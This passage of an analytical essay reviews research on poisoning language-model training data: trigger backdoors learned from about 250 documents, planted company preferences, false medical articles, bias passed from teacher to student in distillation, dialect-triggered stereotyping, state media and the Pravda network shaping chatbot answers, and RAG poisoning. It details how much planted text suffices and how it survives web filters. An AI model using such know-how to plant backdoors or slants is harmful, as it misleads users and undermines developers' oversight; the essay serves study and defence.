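The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The planted share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had processed a similar number of planted documents.

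The invented example predicts this result, because the planted documents were the only evidence about the trigger in every corpus. The example cannot explain why 100 documents were too few. Souly and colleagues found a clue when they resumed training Pythia from a point halfway through, this time with planted text meant to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share of the new training data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

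But the model needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of passages it processes between adjustments to its parameters. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but leave this for others to test.

When the researchers continued training the Pythia model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. A model that simply matched frequencies in its training data would not lose the backdoor this way, since the clean text presumably didn't contain the trigger. More likely, learning other things gradually changes the parameters the backdoor depends on. During the original training runs, larger models may have compensated for their extra clean text by learning more from each planted document.

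The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is a harder test in one respect, because the model already had established behavior before it was trained on the planted examples.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250 documents taught models only to produce gibberish, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading commercial ones. Gibberish is unusually easy to teach because any random string of tokens will do, so the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach every behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more data.

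### Damage to the whole model

Some poisoners want to make a model worse at everything. Every ordinary passage is then evidence against them, so the share of the whole corpus becomes the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models similar to Olmo and corrupted a varying share, ε, of their tokens. They compared the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model, and found that the relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

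Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. According to a standard argument, *a* should be 2. If the loss changes smoothly, a small amount of corruption moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at the lowest point of its loss curve, which is flat there, so a small move does damage proportional to the square of the distance. Ten times as much corruption would then do a hundred times as much damage, and a very small amount would be almost harmless.

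The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues therefore looked for a reason the smooth argument might fail. They propose that rare examples carry a lot of the useful information in the data. A learning method that gives these examples full weight is also vulnerable to poison, but limiting their influence loses some of that information.

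In a simplified model, this trade-off can bring the exponent below 2. If *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of quantities to be learned, and 2 − 2/*q* when examples are plentiful. For *q* = 4, ten times as much poison would multiply the damage by about 4.6 in the first case and about 32 in the second. In both cases, small doses are more harmful relative to large ones than the standard argument implies. The simplified model is a form of linear regression, and applying it to language models depends on a hypothesis about how they learn.

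Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor research does because they wanted to measure general damage. Their results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, since a few hundred documents can largely determine what a model learns about a rare phrase but be far too few to noticeably affect its English.

### Preferences between companies

A preference between two well-known companies is an intermediate case, because the model also learns from what other people have written about them. Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They used no trigger. For 20 new questions about each pair, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company or to the same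 answer with the names swapped.

The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the promoted company won, compared with a clean model of the same size. The percentages in the headings are the share of training tokens that were planted.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
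| 65 million | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 6.0 billion | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the lowest rate, the largest base model moved almost four times as far as the smallest. This does not prove that larger models are easier to influence, because the largest model also saw more planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest, with 20 times as many parameters, trained on 20 times as much text. At a rate of 0.001 per cent, it saw about 520,000 planted tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest model.

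A fairer comparison holds the amount of planted text roughly constant. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01 per cent rate and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001 per cent rate both received 260,000 to 284,000 planted tokens. They moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively, even though the smaller model's planted share was ten times as high. The two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points when each received 2.6 to 2.8 million planted tokens.

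Some of these comparisons are less close. With 500,000 to 600,000 planted tokens, the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 points and the largest model by 11.2. Overall, the amount of planted text still predicts the change in the base models better than the text's share of the corpus does.

That is surprising, because larger corpora should contain more natural text about the same companies. One possible explanation is that few people write sentences that directly rank Citroën above Renault for driving on rough roads, so the planted passages may have supplied most of the direct evidence in every corpus. Another possible explanation is that larger models learned more from each passage. Counting the natural comparisons in each corpus would help decide between these explanations.

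The effect also levelled off. Increasing the planted text tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, raised the largest base model's shift only from 18.7 to 19.0 points. The promoted company still won only about 72 per cent of the time, whereas a model that matched frequencies should have moved closer to 100 per cent as planted comparisons came to outnumber the others. The researchers used only 40 different passages for each pair of companies, so at the higher amount the models may have been memorising the wording instead of strengthening a general preference.

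Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the slant, especially in the larger models. At the lowest rate, the largest model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. At the highest rate, it fell from 19.0 to 2.6, while the smallest model's fell from 18.6 to 7.4. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are hard to distinguish from chance, because clean models of different sizes differed by up to 5 points on the same test after fine-tuning.

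The largest base model moved by 18 to 19 points whether the planted passages were labelled questions and answers or unlabelled prose, but after fine-tuning the unlabelled prose had no detectable effect on that model. Most opinions on the web appear in ordinary prose, so Graf and colleagues' results also bear on accidental bias. They suggest that such text can strongly influence a base model's preference between two companies but have little effect on the finished assistant.

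It is less clear why fine-tuning had this effect. The general chat and safety examples probably contained very few balanced comparisons of the same companies, so they are unlikely to have much reduced the planted passages' share of the evidence. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the models a new way of answering questions that drew less on those passages.

### Medical falsehoods

Planted medical text has to influence a model despite the large amount of accurate medical information in its training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical articles into The Pile, Pythia's training corpus. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, which had more than 14 million references in The Pile and appeared in about 4.5 per cent of its documents.

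In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. This increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent, according to a passage from the study that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. The claim in the article's headline that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" is a considerable exaggeration of that increase.

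A modest effect would be expected from the false articles' share of the evidence. The 60 topics averaged about 233,000 references each, so if vaccines were a typical topic, 2,000 false articles would make up less than 1 per cent of the material on them. The comparison is rough, since one article can contain many references and vaccines may be discussed much more than the average topic.

Even a small increase in medical errors can matter if nobody notices it. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. A benchmark with a few hundred exam questions may contain none on the planted falsehoods. Models trained on more misinformation also became more likely to give harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered, so a model's answers on a topic depend on more than the number of articles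 about it.

TechSpot also reports that changing the prompts and tuning the models on instructions did not solve the problem. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference. The two studies used different models, planted material and tuning data, so their results are not enough to conclude that false facts generally last longer than slants.

Alber and colleagues and Souly and colleagues imply different answers to whether the amount of planted text must grow with the training data. TechSpot quotes Alber and colleagues, the medical researchers, as estimating that a similar attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. Both the training text and the number of articles are 20 times larger than in their 2,000-article attack, so the estimate assumes that the planted share of the corpus has to stay the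 same. If the number needed is constant, as Souly and colleagues imply, 2,000 articles would still be enough.

The assumption of a constant share seems more reasonable for vaccines, because people write about them so often that a corpus 20 times as large would probably contain about 20 times as much accurate text on them. A constant number makes more sense for a false claim about a drug that almost nobody discusses. Checking this would require testing the same falsehood in corpora of different sizes, which neither study did.

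### What reaches the corpus

All of these experiments put planted text directly into the training data. Text on the web has to pass several stages of selection before it reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often public comments would pass them, using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and the filters the Olmo team applied to its own corpus. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages.

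About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with planted ones, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion of web pages into plain text. Of the pages that still contained them, 5.5 per cent passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that a page picked at random from the crawl could carry a planted comment into the corpus:

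0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

For a comment already on a page, the chance is about 4 per cent, the product of the last two numbers. The filters removed most of the pages without detecting anything suspicious. General rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of the remainder. Of the pages with their original comments, only slightly more, 7.2 per cent, passed all three.

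The estimate of 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, which is 0.067 per cent. It may be too high because it counts every page with comments. Fewer than a quarter of those pages accept comments from people without an account, and others may block automated posting in ways that a stored copy does not show. The estimate also applies to only one set of filters, and companies that do not publish their methods may keep more or fewer comments.

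Some web material rarely reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored web pages and found no text advertisements. The advertisements load separately when someone opens the page, so a crawler that saves only the original page misses them.

Planted text can also be lost when developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some do. When Graf and colleagues did this, a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, but planted gibberish survived in only 1.2 per cent. Rewriting would therefore remove nearly all documents like those that Souly and colleagues used. It would be much less effective against biased claims in fluent prose, whether they came from an influence campaign or from people who sincerely held the view.

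### From one model to another

A planted bias can also reach a model whose training data never contained any planted text. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small, inexpensive model, the student, on answers from a larger one, the teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether advertising for an invented company, Gibble, would pass from a teacher with 9 billion parameters to a student with 2 billion.

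In the first experiment, 25 of the teacher's 10,000 fine-tuning examples included advertising, all of them summaries of product reviews. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4 per cent of its review summaries, and the student in 76.9 per cent. Neither model advertised it in other tasks. The student's higher figure could be due to chance, because each model's results varied by 7 to 10 points over three runs.

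The 25 planted examples made up only 0.25 per cent of the teacher's fine-tuning data, but the rest of that data came from 20 other tasks, so they were its only direct examples of how to summarise a review. The teacher had already been through its developer's post-training, which may well have included other summaries, yet the planted examples were enough to change what it had learned there.

In the second experiment, the researchers spread 50 planted examples across the student's tasks, then tested both models on 50 tasks that neither had been fine-tuned on. The teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6 per cent of its answers and the student in 33.4 per cent, a difference far too large to be explained by variation between runs. Across all experiments of this kind, the student showed the planted bias about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on new tasks.

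The students probably generalised more because advertising was a normal part of the answers they were trained on, whereas it was rare in the teacher's training data. Only 0.5 per cent of the teacher's fine-tuning examples contained advertising. But the teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.2 per cent of its answers on the student's tasks, so a similar proportion of the student's training examples would have contained advertising.

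Poisoned teachers and students scored about as well as clean ones on a general knowledge test. The student's developer might therefore have no reason to suspect the teacher, and might mistake the advertising for an accidental quirk. A distilled model can reproduce the proportions in its training data quite faithfully even when those proportions are already far from what people wrote.

### Adding to an existing bias

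Planted text can worsen a bias that a model already has. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions, plus some planted examples in which a prompt in African American English received a racially stereotyped answer. They tested the models on prompts in that dialect and on the same prompts in Standard American English, and scored the toxicity of the answers with an automatic classifier.

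The clean 3-billion-parameter model was already more toxic in response to African American English, with a score of 5.30 compared with 0.80 for Standard American English. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was planted, the scores rose to 35.07 for African American English and 4.47 for Standard American English. The gap between them grew from 4.5 points to 30.6, but the ratio changed much less, from about 6.6 to 7.8. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.60 to 23.84 for African American English and from 0.30 to 11.5 for Standard American English.

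Other results were too uneven for the study to give a reliable estimate of how much planted text is needed. With 50 planted examples among 15,000 clean ones, the larger model scored 16.58 on African American English. With 200 planted examples instead of 50, it scored only 2.43, less than the clean model, while the smaller model scored 66.1. Neither the number of planted examples nor their share explains this pattern. Results can vary by chance from one fine-tuning run to the next, and the classifier's scores may also depend more on particular words than on prejudice.

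Abbas and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check the answers for stereotypes. At the 5 per cent rate, it found them in 72 per cent of the larger model's answers. Some models with low toxicity scores still produced stereotypes in polite language, so measuring toxicity alone could miss much of the harm.

The dialect in effect served as the trigger, so people who speak African American English would set off the backdoor by writing as they normally do. To them, the result would look much like the accidental bias the model had before.

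Accidental skew may make deliberate bias easier to plant. If a corpus contains little natural text in a dialect or language, there is less of it to counteract planted text. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about languages with few speakers online. In the invented example, 250 planted texts barely change a model trained on 10,000 natural comparisons, but they dominate when there are only 100. A corpus with 546 documents in Chichewa from Malawi is much closer to the second situation. Collecting more genuine text from people who speak such languages or dialects would improve the model's answers for them and make them harder to target.

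### Leading models and full post-training

The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion, over 20 times as many, and 250 poisoned documents of the same length would make up about 0.000007 per cent of that. They would still be enough if the required number is constant. The number barely changed over the range the researchers tested, which is good reason to take that possibility seriously, but current models are trained on much more data than that range covers.

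Developers now train models on far more text relative to their size than Souly and colleagues did. Their main experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter, and some with smaller models used up to 40, while the larger Olmo 3 model had well over 100. The extra clean text would rarely contain the trigger, so it would not directly train the model to stop responding to it. But a backdoor might still fade more over the longer training, as it did when the researchers continued training Pythia without planted examples.

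The bigger uncertainty for a slant is whether it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they note that in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gibberish backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor has an advantage over a slant on a common question, because ordinary post-training examples are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger.

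Graf and colleagues tracked a slant only as far as supervised fine-tuning, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning could still reduce or increase any remaining slant, depending on the rewards. Testing this in a large model would require two expensive pretraining runs, one with the planted text and one without, followed by the same complete post-training for both.

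## Influence on training data that is neither accident nor attack

Most of the persuasive text in a corpus comes from people who were not thinking about models. Governments publish news to win over citizens, and companies write to sell products. Such text is slanted on purpose, but it is data poisoning only if the author also meant to change a model. It can slant a model with or without that intent.

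### State media in training data

The most thorough study of such influence concerns governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies, five of them on China. They use "state-coordinated media" for news that a government has scripted or selected, and avoid "propaganda" because people sometimes use it as a political weapon.

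The researchers started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Some of the newspaper articles ran in commercial papers, where readers might not have known who wrote them.

The first study searched for this wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. It compared documents by their five-word sequences, using a score that is 0 when two documents share none and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

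About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. The share was close to this overall rate among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent among those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, and these higher figures matter more for a model's political output.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied wording from both sources, the ratio was 12 to 1.

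Only 12 per cent of the matched documents, or about 0.2 per cent of the corpus, came from a known government or news site. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure using a different method, a count of pages from state media's own websites, which made up 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. The corpora and definitions differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting official sites misses most of the state's wording.

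State media's share is much larger in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues found that it supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. Nearly 60 per cent of those state media pages came from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. State media also supplied 7.7 per cent of pages in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, but all of these came from independent public broadcasters.

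State media made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of those state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025, if the outlets' 2025 classifications are applied to every year. With the 2022 classifications, their share rose from 33 to 82 per cent. The sharpest increase began in late 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Newsrooms that wanted to keep their work away from AI companies thus made the remaining state media pages more one-sided, without any increase in published propaganda.

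### What the text does to a model

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web text, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Each model completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The models had therefore very probably seen such text in training, but memorisation alone does not show that the text changed their answers about politics.

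In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause directly. They took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the model without the extra pretraining. If the documents had no effect, the new version's answers should be judged more favourable about half the time.

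After 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets also made the model more favourable, but less so. Comparing the sets separates the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese text in general.

A win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not how much they changed, and some of the changes were large. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democratic country. After training on the same number of ordinary web pages instead, it still described China as autocratic.

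The model in the experiment was probably easier to influence because it had seen very little Chinese text before and the scripted articles came near the end of training, when examples tend to have more effect. A commercial model has seen far more Chinese text from other sources. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism, not an estimate of how much state media has changed any commercial model.

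The effect was strongest when the researchers asked their questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. This suggested a test for commercial models. If they had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

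In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

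A larger test, with language models as judges, showed the same gap in four commercial models. The gap was wider in each company's larger model. The Chinese answer won 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6 per cent and 84.0 per cent.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with about 950 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and again the Chinese answers were more favourable. The researchers also examined a sample of Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT. Half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and only 30 per cent were for information or opinions. A slant in the answers could therefore spread through text that people submit or publish under their own names.

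Chinese writers may also think better of China's government than English-speaking writers do, and a model could pick up that difference from text that no official had scripted. The last study addresses this possibility by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English, using about 134 prompts per country.

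The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. In the freest countries, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so. If patriotism alone explained the Chinese results, free countries should have shown the same gap. The pattern also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself.

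Countries that differ in press freedom also differ in many other ways, so the sixth study cannot establish cause by itself. It also cannot separate the effect of governments publishing favourable text from the effect of their suppressing criticism. Censorship alone could make a corpus more favourable, and a search for state phrases would not detect it.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

Because peer review took almost a year and a half, the companies had largely retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated three of the studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

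The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose Chinese answer won 59 per cent of comparisons. This was only because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds about 40 times those of the average model. Comparing one model's answers in two languages can therefore reveal a slant that is stronger in one language, but not a slant that is equally strong in both.

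*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account in Good Authority, shows that the link with press freedom also persisted for GPT-5.5. The reruns are harder to compare with the original results because they leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent. If a model mostly refuses the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may not represent how it handles the subject.

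*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The new models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the researchers now looked for the missing words anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer had more chances to match. These changes affect state phrases and ordinary web phrases alike, so they should not favour either kind within the same model.

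### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. Their two collections capture only part of the Chinese state's influence on the media, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one trained without state media. They reasonably rest their case on how well a single explanation fits all six studies. The evidence is strong that state text is in the training data and can shift an open model, but weaker on how much of the gap in commercial models that text explains.

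Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent". They write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past, though they expect attempts in future. The Chinese government clearly intended to influence newspaper readers, but it may have influenced models merely because its articles are plentiful, consistently worded and free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access. The same could apply to other large institutions. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also shape models' answers in the agencies' own languages.

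These findings seem to conflict with those of Bladon and Bent, who found that most base models they tested were close to neutral in disputes between countries, but the two teams asked about different things. State media contains a great deal about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, but nothing about who was right in an invented airspace incident. Bladon and Bent's main results also come from English prompts, where Chinese-language state media should have the least effect. When they used Chinese prompts, all seven base models moved towards China, by an average of 0.32 on their scale, which raises the odds of siding with China by about 38 per cent. The shift is small, and machine translation of the scenarios might account for some of it, but it is in the direction Waight and colleagues would predict.

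Waight and colleagues audited finished assistants, so post-training could still have caused part of the gap in commercial models. A developer might, for example, do most of its post-training in English and leave the model's Chinese answers closer to the pretraining corpus. Asking the base and chat versions of the same open models the study's questions in both languages would help separate the effects of the two stages.

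### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages, and it may be a deliberate attempt to influence models. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites published about 3.6 million articles that year. They collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

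In February 2025 a US non-profit, the American Sunlight Project, warned that the network was probably designed to manipulate AI models rather than to attract human readers. It called this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model), a term that the AI Incident Database also records. The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", though his remark is evidence only of an ambition.

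Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's conclusion. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

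The 34 citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of them, and the other 20 came from prompts that closely followed particular Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

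That inference is doubtful. Planted text has the most effect where there is little other text to compete with it, so the effects of a successful campaign would also appear mainly on obscure subjects. Chatbots go wrong on these subjects because reliable coverage is lacking, and the false claims they then repeat come from the network's articles. Alyukov and colleagues think the network is unlikely to be targeting data voids on purpose, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But publishing millions of articles will fill some of those voids even without targeting them.

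The more important finding is the low rate of false answers. It comes from 13 prompts on a single day, so it is not a reliable estimate for chatbots in general, but it suggests that NewsGuard's figure of 33 per cent reflects especially difficult questions.

### Training and search

Neither audit shows that the Pravda network changed what any model had learned. Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system finds pages related to the user's question and adds passages from them to the prompt, which the model uses to write its answer. This process does not change the model's parameters. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it this way. Even Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", although their title refers to infected AI tools.

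A page can influence a model's answers through search as soon as a search engine lists it, and a single page may be enough if it is the only one on the subject. To influence a model through training, text has to get through a developer's filters, usually in hundreds of copies or more, and it takes effect only in the next model. Influence through search ends when the page disappears or the developer blocks the site, while influence through training lasts until further training changes the parameters, and the model cannot show the user the source of that influence.

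Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes shows how much search can affect a model's answers without changing the model. They asked four models who owns places such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them, and gave them different articles. Passages from Wikipedia brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's own account in seven of eight tests. Passages from state media moved the answers away from that account in eight of 16 tests and closer to it in two.

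Answers differed most between languages when the system used only media from the country whose language the question was in, such as only Russian outlets for a question in Russian. Those outlets' English articles for foreign readers had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. Mixing the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate when measured against Wikipedia. The four models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old, and newer ones may evaluate sources better.

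Audits of chatbots in 2026 also mostly concern search. In July the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent explicitly refuted them. Demos calls planting false material for chatbots to find "RAG poisoning", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. The term can be confusing because the practice need not involve training data.

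In October the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects it chose because mainstream media hardly covered them. Its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), says that each model repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. But a larger, automated study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

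These results are compatible because the researchers asked chatbots different questions and counted different things. A chatbot will rarely repeat propaganda when asked how the war is going, but it is much more likely to do so when asked about an obscure rumour, and people often turn to chatbots to ask about such rumours.

The network could still affect training. A corpus might contain almost no text contradicting a false claim that the network repeats in many languages, and removing duplicates would not catch every translation. Because of this risk, the developers of TildeOpen, a language model, excluded the network's sites from their training data. To test whether other models have learned from the sites, researchers could turn off search and ask about claims that appeared almost nowhere else, then put the same questions to a model trained before the claims were published.

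### Writing to be recommended

Companies have long written web pages to rank well in search engines, and some now write to be recommended by chatbots. In June 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that companies were using Reddit to manipulate the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI search. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites that report, along with a marketing case study about how a "persona-led community strategy" on Reddit improved a brand's visibility in language models.

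Writing aimed at chatbots is not always deceptive. A manufacturer that publishes clear specifications under its own name makes a chatbot's answers more accurate, even if it wrote the page with chatbots in mind. It deceives people if its staff pose as satisfied customers, even when everything they write about the product is true. A chatbot that summarises their posts may present advertising as the independent opinion of several users.

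A company can influence a chatbot's recommendations with much less effort through search than through training data. Graf and colleagues needed about 520,000 planted tokens to move the largest base model they tested by 11 points, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The comments in their simulation averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so that much text would be about 10,400 comments. If 4 per cent of comments get through collection and filtering, the company would have to post about 260,000. By contrast, one popular discussion that a chatbot finds whenever someone asks for a recommendation could influence customers the same week.

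Some promotional text will enter training corpora because crawlers collect text from the same forums that chatbots search. A company that writes it only to appear in chatbots' search results may therefore unintentionally give future models a slight preference for its products.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people add misleading data to protest against AI companies that train on their work without permission. The best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the University of Chicago. Glaze alters an artist's pictures slightly to make their style harder for an image generator to imitate. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator itself. For example, it can change the pixels of a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but a model extracts the features of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when a user asks for dogs.

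This is data poisoning by any ordinary definition, since the aim is to change how a model behaves. Artists who use it can reply that the pictures harm only developers who take them without asking. That argument has some force when the developer is a company that ignores an artist's refusal, but less when the harm falls on a researcher who downloads a public dataset without knowing what is in it, or on the people who later use the model.

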